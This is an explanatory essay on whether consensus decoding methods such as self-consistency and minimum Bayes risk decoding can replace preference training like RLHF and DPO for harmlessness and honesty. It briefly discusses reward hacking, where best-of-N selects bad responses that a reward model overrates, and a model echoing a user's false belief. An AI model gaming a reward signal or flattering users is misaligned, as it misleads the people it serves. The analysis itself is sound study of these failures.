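# Can consensus decoding stand in for preference training on safety?

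## How consensus decoding and preference training work

Consensus decoding methods draw several responses to the same prompt from a language model and return the one that agrees best with the rest. Preference training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using many judgements by people or another model about which of two responses is better. It is the established approach, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its best-known form as a crucial tool for building current systems. Collecting the judgements is laborious.

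Consensus decoding needs no such judgements, which raises the question of whether it can replace preference training for two goals, harmlessness and honesty. Harmlessness means giving no dangerous help, without refusing harmless requests. Honesty means not asserting what the model itself represents as false and not overstating its confidence, so an honest model can still be inaccurate. The definition of consensus decoding includes neither goal, so any effect on them has to come from the responses the method starts with.

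### Why one prompt yields many responses

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

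$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Sampling a different token early on changes the context for every later step, so two runs on the same prompt can end with different wording or different conclusions.

A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. The software divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them to probabilities. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they have about 94% and 6%, and at temperature 2 about 67% and 33%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, a commercial service may give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load, which changes how many requests a server processes together, and therefore the order in which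 it adds numbers and the rounding errors that result.

Consensus decoding relies on deliberate randomness, since identical samples would leave nothing to compare. Lowering the temperature makes the samples more alike, so agreement rises even though the model has no new information. The temperature therefore affects how strong a signal agreement is.

Searching for the single most probable response, an obvious alternative to consensus decoding, works badly. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 experiment by Stahlberg and Byrne in which the most probable output was often the empty string. The probability of a good long answer is spread over thousands of near-identical wordings, so each wording can be less probable than an empty answer, which can be written only one way. Consensus methods avoid this problem by pooling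 responses that mean much the same thing.

### Voting over final answers

The simplest consensus method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced for problems with a definite answer. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) and sampled 40 such chains for each question. A simple parser then cut the final answer out of each chain, and the method returned whichever answer occurred most often. With $a_1, \dots, a_m$ for the extracted answers, the rule is

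$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they do not. If ten chains end in 18 six times, in 26 three times and in 14 once, the method returns 18. The six winning chains may have nothing else in common.

Consensus decoding rests on the assumption that correct reasoning, however varied, tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% correct with greedy decoding to 74.4% with the vote. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability, adjusted for length, that the model gave to the chain of reasoning. This scored almost the same, 74.1%, because the model gave similar probabilities to all its chains, so the weights did not separate good solutions from bad ones.

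Self-consistency uses no labels or extra training, but it needs a program to be able to check whether two answers are equal. A refusal or a page of medical advice has no final answer to extract. Wang and colleagues suggested that the method could extend to open-ended text with a good measure of whether two responses agree.

### From votes to average similarity

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which machine translation researchers were using two decades before chatbots, can use such a measure as its central part, the utility function. This function, $U(y, y')$, scores how good response $y$ would be if $y'$ were the reference answer.

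Jinnai and colleagues derive the method in steps. Ideally one would choose the candidate with the highest expected utility against the responses that people would write. Nobody has that distribution of human responses, so the method puts the model's own distribution in its place. Summing over every possible response is out of the question, so a sample of $N$ responses takes the place of the full distribution. In standard practice the same $N$ responses, the set $Y$, also serve as the candidates. What remains is

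$$y_{\mathrm{MBR}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y')$$

Consensus decoding scores each response by its average utility against all the samples and returns the one with the highest score. It uses model responses in place of human ones. This matters for safety because the method approximates the response that people would rate best only to the extent that the model's typical output resembles what people would write.

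Voting is the special case in which $U$ is 1 when two responses give the same final answer and 0 otherwise. The average is then the share of samples that agree with $y$, so the most common answer scores highest. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this identity to show that self-consistency is a form of MBR decoding. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) applies the same interpretation to the "consensus" results for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

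For open-ended text, the utility function has to give credit for similarity, not just exact matches. Some utility functions, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count overlapping words. Others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Others, such as BLEURT and COMET, are neural networks that output a score directly. MBR decoding inherits the faults of its utility function. Bertsch and colleagues cite earlier findings that BLEU biases the output towards shorter sentences, and that COMET leads to more errors in names and numbers because it is not sensitive enough to them. This insensitivity matters for honesty because if a score barely distinguishes 1912 from 1921, two responses that contradict each other on a date will count as agreeing.

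### A worked example: finding the medoid

MBR decoding returns what statisticians call the medoid, the sample closest on average to all the others. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai and Ariu, 2024) derives this equivalence by treating negative utility as distance. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) explains that a medoid must be one of the actual data points. People sometimes loosely call it the centroid, but a centroid is an average position that may not match any data point.

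Take the question of why the sky is blue, and suppose that a model gives four responses:

- A: Air scatters blue light more than red light.
- B: Air molecules scatter short wavelengths most, so blue light reaches the eye from every direction.
- C: Blue light scatters across the sky, while red light passes mostly straight through.
- D: The sky reflects the blue of the sea.

No two are identical, so an exact-match vote would end in a four-way tie. A similarity function might give the following scores (invented for illustration).

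| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.725** |
| **B** | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.650 |
| **C** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.675 |
| **D** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.450 |

A has the highest average, so it is the medoid. The 1.0 that each response scores against itself adds the same amount to every row, so it does not affect the ranking. D, the false response, comes last because it resembles none of the others. B is arguably the best explanation, but it loses to A because its extra detail makes it less similar to C.

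Suppose instead that B and C are paraphrases of D, and that the three sea-reflection responses score 0.9 against one another and 0.3 against A. Each of the three then averages 0.775 and A averages 0.475, so the method returns a false response. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and none of the numbers in either table depend on whether a response is true.

The medoid also has to come from the sample. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) states that, over raw text, existing MBR methods can do no better than the lowest-risk response the model generated. If a task's responses can be mapped onto a simpler mathematical structure, a formula can sometimes give the best answer directly, even if no sample contains it, but there is no such formula for ordinary prose. These methods therefore can't return a safe prose response to a request if the model never generates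 one.

The other practical limit is computation. With $N$ samples, MBR decoding makes $N(N-1)$ comparisons, or 16,256 for 128 samples, and each may require running a neural network. Jinnai and Ariu used an existing fast algorithm for finding medoids to run MBR decoding four to eight times faster with little loss of quality.

### Asking a model to find the consensus

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) dropped the utility function. They sampled responses, usually eight, put them all in one prompt, and instructed the same model to "select the most consistent response based on majority consensus". The model outputs the number of its chosen response. The method works on any kind of text and doesn't require anyone to define similarity in advance.

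Where answers could be counted exactly, the model's choice was nearly as accurate as an ordinary vote. With PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, universal self-consistency scored 90.2% on GSM8K, against 90.4% for the vote, and 37.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 37.9%. Shuffling the order of the responses made little difference. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues went from eight responses to sixteen, which they attributed to the model's difficulty with long prompts and its imperfect counting. Unlike a vote's margin, the model's choice also doesn't show how strongly the responses agreed.

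Two other results from Chen and colleagues concern consensus in general. They calculated that a perfect selector, choosing from the same eight samples, would have scored 57.2% on MATH. For roughly one problem in five, the samples included a correct answer but the majority answer was wrong. On summarisation, they changed one word of the instruction to ask for the most *detailed* response instead of the most consistent one. Scores on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, rose by 2.2 points on government reports and 1.3 on television transcripts. They acknowledge that the most consistent response is not necessarily the best.

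Universal self-consistency has a model choose the response, so factors other than agreement can also affect the choice. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) lists potential bias in the judging model among the method's drawbacks, along with the delay of an extra pass. A model told to find the majority view may still favour the response it would rate highest. This could help or hinder safety, but it makes the method a less clean test of what agreement alone can do.

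### Preference training

Preference training starts with annotators comparing pairs of responses. For each prompt $x$, an annotator marks one response as better ($y_w$, for "winner") and the other as worse ($y_l$). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. A user asked who the president of South Africa was, and one model named Jacob Zuma. The user preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as harmlessness and tone that have no single correct wording. One early and influential dataset, hh-rlhf, consists of human comparisons made for helpful and harmless dialogue.

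The next step is to train a reward model, which gives any response a score $r(x, y)$. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single number. They then fit it to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which ties the chance that one response beats another to the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

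Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the reward model ranks the responses to a prompt, but its scores have no natural zero that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The usual objective is

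$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the same model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the language model would find responses that score well by exploiting the reward model's errors.

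The objective has an exact solution, which shows what preference training can do in principle:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

The ideal trained model weights each response by its probability under the reference policy times a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer to a dangerous request 19 times in 20 and refuses once. If the refusal scores 2 points higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of $e^{4}$, about 55, and the ideal trained model refuses roughly three times in four. A majority vote over the reference policy's samples would almost always return the harmful answer.

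Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model: the solution above ties each reward to the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference policy's, so that ratio can take the place of $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then consists of minimising the following loss over the preference pairs, which makes the winner of each pair more probable relative to the loser:

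$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The judgements can also come from a language model, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where the model compares the responses against a list of written principles. When people make the judgements, they often disagree. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, give 25% as the usual level of disagreement in preference annotation. A reward model therefore summarises noisy opinions, and it also reflects whatever the annotators overlooked or got wrong.

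### Best-of-N: the same reward without the training

A reward model can also choose between finished responses. In best-of-N sampling the language model stays as it is. The system draws $N$ responses, scores each one and returns the top scorer:

$$y_{\mathrm{BoN}} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; r(x, y)$$

Jinnai and colleagues note that best-of-N sampling requires developers to update only the reward model when preferences change, and that it works on models that outsiders can query but not retrain. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that it solves the reinforcement learning problem within the sampled set with no penalty term. Selecting hard on an imperfect score can therefore lower true quality, a failure known as reward over-optimisation.

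Best-of-N is the method most similar to MBR decoding, and the two formulas differ only in the score. Both can choose from the same $N$ responses, and neither can return anything else. If a safe response turns up once in 20 samples on average, a draw of 32 contains at least one about 81% of the time. Best-of-N with a good reward model will select that response, while MBR decoding will score it lower because it is unlike most of the others.

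### What each method takes as input

| Method | Needs, besides the prompt | Uses judgements of better and worse? | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Samples; a way to extract the final answer | No | No |
| MBR decoding | Samples; a utility function | Not with a plain similarity score | No |
| Universal self-consistency | Samples; one more call to a model | Not by instruction | No |
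| Best-of-N | Samples; a reward model | Yes | No |
| RLHF | Prompts; a reward model; a reference policy | Yes | Yes |
| DPO | Preference pairs; a reference policy | Yes | Yes |

The column on judgements, not the last column, separates consensus decoding from preference training. Best-of-N, for example, applies learned preferences without changing the weights. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. It uses the MBR score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the model learns to produce in one attempt the kind of response that would have won the comparison. This method changes the weights but needs only samples and a utility function, with no preference labels or reference answers.

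MBR decoding can also draw on judgements of quality. BLEURT, the utility function in that experiment, is a network trained partly on human ratings of text, so its scores reflect a little human opinion. The utility function can also be a language model that rates quality directly, and then MBR decoding no longer tests agreement alone.

The samples can also reflect preferences the model learned in earlier training. Chen and colleagues ran part of their study on gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, so any gain from consensus there came on top of preference training. Jinnai and colleagues drew samples from a version of Mistral 7B that had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but not preference training. Results from that kind of model are better evidence of whether consensus could replace preference training.

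## The case for agreement as a substitute, and the case that it only repeats the model's habits

Replacing preference training with consensus decoding relies on two assumptions about the reference policy, the model that supplies the samples. The first is that it already tends to give good responses. The second, which also underlies self-consistency, is that bad responses scatter because they go wrong in different ways. If both are true, the response that agrees best with the rest is more likely to be good than one picked at random, and nobody has to label anything.

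### How voting raises accuracy

The Marquis de Condorcet made a similar argument about juries in 1785. Suppose that an odd number $M$ of jurors vote on a yes-or-no question, that each has the same probability $p$ of being right, and that their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{M-k}$$

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three automatic classifiers by majority vote and uses this version of the theorem. Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ jurors are right, and the sum covers every $k$ that makes a majority. If each juror has a 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of 5 jurors is right 84% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is right 98% of the time. If each juror has a 30% chance, those figures fall to 16% and 2%.

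Majority voting turns even a modest tendency towards the right answer into a strong one. The safety gain could be large when a model is already mostly safe. If a model gives an unsafe response to a prompt one time in 20, a majority of five independent samples would be unsafe about one time in 860.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this view. On arithmetic problems, voting added roughly 3 to 6 percentage points for UL2-20B, a small and weak model, and 9 to 23 points for the much larger LaMDA-137B and GPT-3. Voting has more correct answers to amplify when the model is right more often to begin with.

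The 50% threshold applies only when there are two options. If wrong answers scatter, the right answer can win with far less than half of the votes, because it only has to be more common than each wrong answer separately. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound for this case. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the right answer, $p_2$ the probability of the most common wrong one, and $m$ the number of possible answers. If $p_1$ is larger than $p_2$, then after $b$ samples

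$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le (m-1)\,e^{-bs}, \qquad s = -\log\!\big(1 - (\sqrt{p_1} - \sqrt{p_2})^2\big)$$

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Here $s$ is about 0.055, and a vote over 100 samples has a less than 3% chance of picking a wrong answer. If all the errors were the same wrong answer, the vote would almost certainly pick it.

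Real models do benefit from scattered errors. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, at each of 500 competition maths problems. The model was right more than half of the time on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%. More than half of the problems that voting solved were therefore ones the model usually got wrong.

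### Agreement in free text

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, extended the argument to text that a program can't compare by exact match. They hypothesised that responses with compatible meanings have similar embeddings, so that good responses form a dense region and bad ones lie around the edges.

Embedding-based agreement, the method Ontalvilla and colleagues propose, turns each sampled response into an embedding. A standard algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters and chooses the number of clusters automatically. The method then returns the response closest to the centroid of the largest cluster. It needs no labels or training. They tested it with Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-8B as the main models, on maths problems (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval) and news summaries (CNN/DailyMail). They generated 512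 responses to each prompt and repeatedly drew subsets of up to 256.

A simpler rule, tested on MATH500, skips the clustering and returns the response nearest the centroid of all the samples. A reversed version, run as a check, returns the farthest response. With 256 samples, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Model | Random sample | Largest cluster | Nearest to global centroid | Farthest from global centroid |
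|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 52.8 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 84.5 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 74.7 |

Ontalvilla and colleagues conclude that the simple rule performs almost as well as the full method, and that choosing the farthest response lowers performance by nearly 20 points. These figures are averages, and the results differ between the models. For Llama, the simple rule ties with the full method, and the farthest response is 23 points worse than a random one. For Qwen, the simple rule gains less than one point while the full method gains more than five, and choosing the farthest response lowers performance by about 10 points.

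The simple rule is a form of MBR decoding. Scale each embedding $e_i$ to length 1 and use cosine similarity as the utility function. The average utility of response $i$ is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e_i^{\top} e_j = e_i^{\top}\bar{e}$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the centroid. The response with the highest average similarity to the others is therefore the one whose embedding is nearest the centroid, which makes this experiment a direct test of whether the medoid is a good choice.

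The embedding result is good evidence that responses far from the centre are worse, but weaker evidence that the centre is best, since some distant responses may be garbled or incomplete. Embeddings also capture more than correctness. For Llama, an ordinary vote over final answers reached 71.9% with 256 samples, 8 points above the embedding method. Ontalvilla and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in wording and reasoning structure, which can separate two solutions that reach the same answer.

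The gains were smallest on summaries, the task most like ordinary conversation. The method added 0.8 points of ROUGE-1 for Llama 3.1-8B, 0.4 for Qwen 3-8B, and nothing for the larger Qwen 32B. Good paraphrases can score low on ROUGE-1, so it may understate the benefit. Ontalvilla and colleagues did not test the method on dialogue or measure harmlessness.

### The MBR choice is the response nearest the model's own distribution

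The case against substitution can start from a result by Jinnai and colleagues, who proved that MBR decoding returns the single response at the smallest Wasserstein distance from the model's own samples. They proved this to justify using agreement as a restraint on a reward model.

The Wasserstein distance measures how much work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another. One can picture each distribution as sand piled up on the possible responses. Moving one unit of sand from response $y_i$ to response $y_j$ costs $C(y_i, y_j)$, and the distance is the total cost of the cheapest way to turn the first arrangement into the second:

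$$W(P, Q) = \min_{\mu} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mu_{ij}\, C(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $\mu_{ij}$ is the amount of sand that moves from $y_i$ to $y_j$. It can't be negative, the amounts leaving $y_i$ must add up to $P(y_i)$, and the amounts arriving at $y_j$ must add up to $Q(y_j)$.

Moving probability from response $y_i$ to response $y_j$ counts as a distance of $1 - U(y_i, y_j)$, which is small when the two are similar. (Jinnai and colleagues use $-U$. Adding 1 raises every distance by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.) The two distributions to compare are $\pi_y$, which describes a system that always returns $y$ and so has all its probability there, and $\hat{\pi}_{\text{ref}}$, which puts probability $1/N$ on each of the $N$ samples.

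All the sand starts on $y$, so nothing can leave any other response, and $\mu_{ij} = 0$ whenever $y_i$ is not $y$. Each sample must still receive its $1/N$, which can come only from $y$. This leaves exactly one way to move the sand, so there is nothing to minimise and the distance is just the cost of that one plan:

$$W(\pi_y, \hat{\pi}_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \in Y} \big(1 - U(y, y')\big) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y')$$

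The last sum, divided by $N$, is the score that MBR decoding maximises. A higher score means a smaller distance, so the response with the highest average utility is nearest the sample distribution, which completes the proof. In the earlier example about the sky, response A had an average utility of 0.725, so its distance is 0.275. The false response, D, has a distance of 0.55.

Jinnai and colleagues also checked the relationship on real text. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from their Mistral model, reduced the embeddings to ten dimensions, and compared each response's MBR score with its distance from the centre. The correlation was about −0.85, both on general instructions and on prompts from a harmlessness dataset. Both quantities came from the same embedding model, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. A response's distance from the centre was almost uncorrelated with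 its probability under the model. MBR decoding therefore favours the most representative response, which is usually not the most probable one.

### Why agreement adds no values

The distance in this proof depends only on the samples and the utility function. When the utility function is a plain similarity score, as in the sky example, it does not measure honesty or harmlessness. For example, a model might agree with a user's false belief in 15 of 20 responses and correct it in the other 5. If the two groups are about equally uniform, consensus decoding returns a response that agrees with the user, which makes the model's existing tendency more consistent but does not improve it.

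The RLHF objective combines a reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. MBR decoding has a counterpart to the penalty, measured by a different distance, but no counterpart to the reward, so it cannot choose a rare response for being better.

In Bay and Yearick's data, at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 45%. A perfect scorer could have closed the whole gap using the same samples. Bay and Yearick expect real reward models to fall between the two figures, depending on how well they rank answers. Using a scorer that can favour rare responses also risks reward over-optimisation, because it may pick a rare bad response that a vote would have rejected.

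It would go too far to say that MBR decoding merely counts heads. Suppose that the samples fall into two groups and that a share $q$ belongs to the first. Let $a$ be the average similarity within that group, $h$ the average similarity within the other, and $c$ the similarity between members of different groups. With many samples, the first group wins when

$$q\,(a - c) > (1 - q)\,(h - c)$$

If $a$ is 0.9, $h$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.2, the first group wins with just over 36% of the samples. A minority can win if its members are similar enough to each other, which could help refusals if they share stock phrases. An equally uniform group of bad responses would have the same advantage.

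More samples do not solve the problem either. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied how far the chosen response can fall short of the ideal one. They define regret as the difference in expected utility between the two, measured against the responses that people would write. If the utility function is an inner product of embeddings with $d$ dimensions, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

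$$\text{Regret}_n \le 3\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + \tfrac{36}{n}\sqrt{d\log d} + 2\,W(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}})$$

Increasing the number of samples $n$ shrinks the parts of the bound that contain it, but doesn't change the distance between human and model responses. The bound establishes that more sampling can't guarantee a good result if the model's responses are far from human ones. It is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that such a model must do badly. It is also too loose to predict actual regret. With 768-dimensional embeddings, a common size, the term containing $d$ alone exceeds 1, the highest possible utility, until $n$ passes about 2,600.

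Even matching human responses would not be enough for safety. $P_{\text{human}}$ describes what people would write, which can differ from what they would judge best. A typical human reply to a dangerous question could be careless or false. Preference training can target better answers than people typically write, because annotators judge answers instead of writing them.

### How well the two claims hold up

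Models already tend towards good responses on many questions, but not on a substantial minority. Li and Long sampled nine solutions to each of 500 competition maths problems from gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A wrong answer won the vote on 28.4% of the problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost on 6.6% of the problems. In most of the other failures, no sample was right, so no rule for choosing among the nine could have helped. Li and Long limited each solution to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut some off and raised the failure rate. Newer models would also fail on fewer of these problems, but the same pattern can recur on questions they still find hard.

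When a model's most common answer is wrong, sampling more makes the result worse. Li and Long prove a matching bound for this case, showing that the chance that the vote finds the right answer falls exponentially as the number of samples grows. They call voting a "mode amplifier", the mode being the most common answer. Bay and Yearick reach the same conclusion from the law of large numbers. With more samples, the observed frequencies approach the model's true probabilities, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer whether or not it is correct. Given 10,000 attempts at each grade-school maths problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved every problem at least once, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 87%.

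Consensus decoding suits weak models least. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports that the most common answer from a small model is often wrong. Drawing fewer samples saves computation but does not change which answer is most common. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues asked UL2-20B to join the last letters of four words after showing it examples with two words. It scored 0% with both greedy decoding and a vote over 40 samples.

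Condorcet's formula also may not hold across a set of questions, even if the model's average accuracy is high. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 yes-or-no questions and a 40% chance on each of 40 others, for an average accuracy of 70%. A majority of 25 votes gets almost all of the 60 right but only about 15% of the 40, so voting lowers the model's accuracy to 66%. The formula gives 98% for a model with a 70% chance on every question. Similarly, if a model is unsafe on 5% of prompts and unsafe every time on those prompts, voting leaves the rate at 5%.

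Whether bad responses scatter depends on why the model fails. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) separate slips in reasoning, which vary from sample to sample, from gaps in knowledge, which tend to lead every sample to the same mistake. Voting can cancel only the slips. They synthesise other people's results and acknowledge having no quantitative way to predict which kind of error a task will produce. Voting suits arithmetic because a calculation can go wrong in many ways. There is less reason to expect scatter when the model repeats a popular misconception or gives dangerous instructions that a user requested.

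Consensus decoding needs no labels to run. A strong majority shows that the model's answer is stable, but Li and Long argue that only labelled examples can show how often a stable answer is correct. To check whether the method works, a developer relying on agreement for safety would therefore still need people, or some other trusted source, to judge a test set of responses. That could cost far less than collecting preferences for training.

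### Whether pretraining already contains the values

Supporters of substitution can reply that the model already has the values it needs, and that preference training mostly brings them out. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, exposes it to an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong.

One version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which style of response to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information it takes to adapt a pretrained model to a task. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks, which supports the view that adaptation can be a small change. This doesn't show that consensus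 decoding can make the change, because even a small program specifies which of the model's behaviours to use, while consensus decoding selects whichever is most typical.

The strongest evidence for the reply comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They gave a pretrained model pairs of responses, each with a claim that one was more helpful and harmless than the other, but no human labels. Their algorithm searched for a set of true-or-false labels for these claims that made sense together. It started with a few random labels and added others one at a time, preferring labels that the model could predict from the rest. It also ruled out contradictions, such as A being better than B and B being better than A.

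Models trained on these labels judged helpfulness and harmlessness better than models trained on crowdsourced human labels. Wen and colleagues then used the method to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they depend on how that model rates safety. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied the same technique to moral judgements, and its reward model reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of a model trained with human supervision.

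These results suggest that human preference labels are less necessary than they seem, but they are much weaker evidence for consensus decoding. Wen and colleagues looked for agreement among judgements of many different examples, then used those judgements to train a reward model and then an assistant, which is preference training with a different source of labels. People also still chose the value by writing a statement about being helpful and harmless.

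Another of their findings counts against the simpler method. When they asked the pretrained models directly for judgements, using a carefully optimised prompt, accuracy was often no better than guessing. The models contained enough information to judge the responses well, but their ordinary answers didn't reflect it, so a vote over those answers would have improved accuracy little. A model could likewise contain a good understanding of harm and still produce mostly harmful replies to a dangerous request.

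Wen and colleagues also built a test that their method should fail. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which poem in each pair was better. The method did no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Widely shared ideas such as honesty are probably easier to recover than this invented preference, but a developer's particular rule about which medical questions to answer may be similarly hard.

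Agreement can do more when developers use it for training. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that merely concentrating a model's answers can't correct a wrong majority or systematically produce right answers where there were none. Its method trains the model on a signal from consensus and goes beyond both limits. On competition maths problems that the original model solved in under a quarter of its samples, average accuracy rose by 51.9 points. On problems that it had never solved, the share with at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose by 33.3 points. Training changes the weights, so what a model learns on one problem can help on another, whereas consensus decoding treats each prompt separately.

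The reply therefore succeeds only if the right values shape the model's ordinary responses before any preference training, rather than merely being represented somewhere in its weights. Safe and honest responses have to be typical even on dangerous or misleading prompts, and the utility function has to rate them as more similar to one another than to the bad ones.

Developers may be able to bring a model closer to this condition. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about misaligned AI systems in the pretraining data can make the final model less aligned, and that adding more positive text about AI produced better-aligned models than later training alone. A pretrained model's typical behaviour therefore depends partly on the text its developers include. If they chose well enough, consensus decoding could make that behaviour more reliable, but the values would have come from their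 choice of text.

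## Using agreement to restrain a reward model

Agreement can help a system that already has a reward model, though it supplies no values of its own. Jinnai and colleagues built a system in which a reward model scores each sampled response and a second term favours responses that resemble the other samples. Used this way, consensus decoding complements preference training, and how much it adds depends on how often the reward model is wrong.

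### Why best-of-N improves and then worsens

A reward model's score for a response combines true quality with some error, and best-of-N returns the response with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding an excellent response, but also of finding a bad one that the reward model overrates. When the second effect outweighs the first, the result is reward over-optimisation, often called reward hacking.

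Suppose that 20% of a model's responses are good, 79% are mediocre, and 1% are bad but have some quirk that earns them the top score. The reward model ranks everything else correctly. Best-of-N then returns a good response whenever the sample contains at least one good response and no quirky one, which has probability

$$0.99^N - 0.79^N$$

This comes to 20% for one sample, 77% for 8, 83% for 16, 28% for 128 and under 1% for 512. The reward model's score is badly wrong for only one response in a hundred, but with enough samples best-of-N almost always returns one of those responses.

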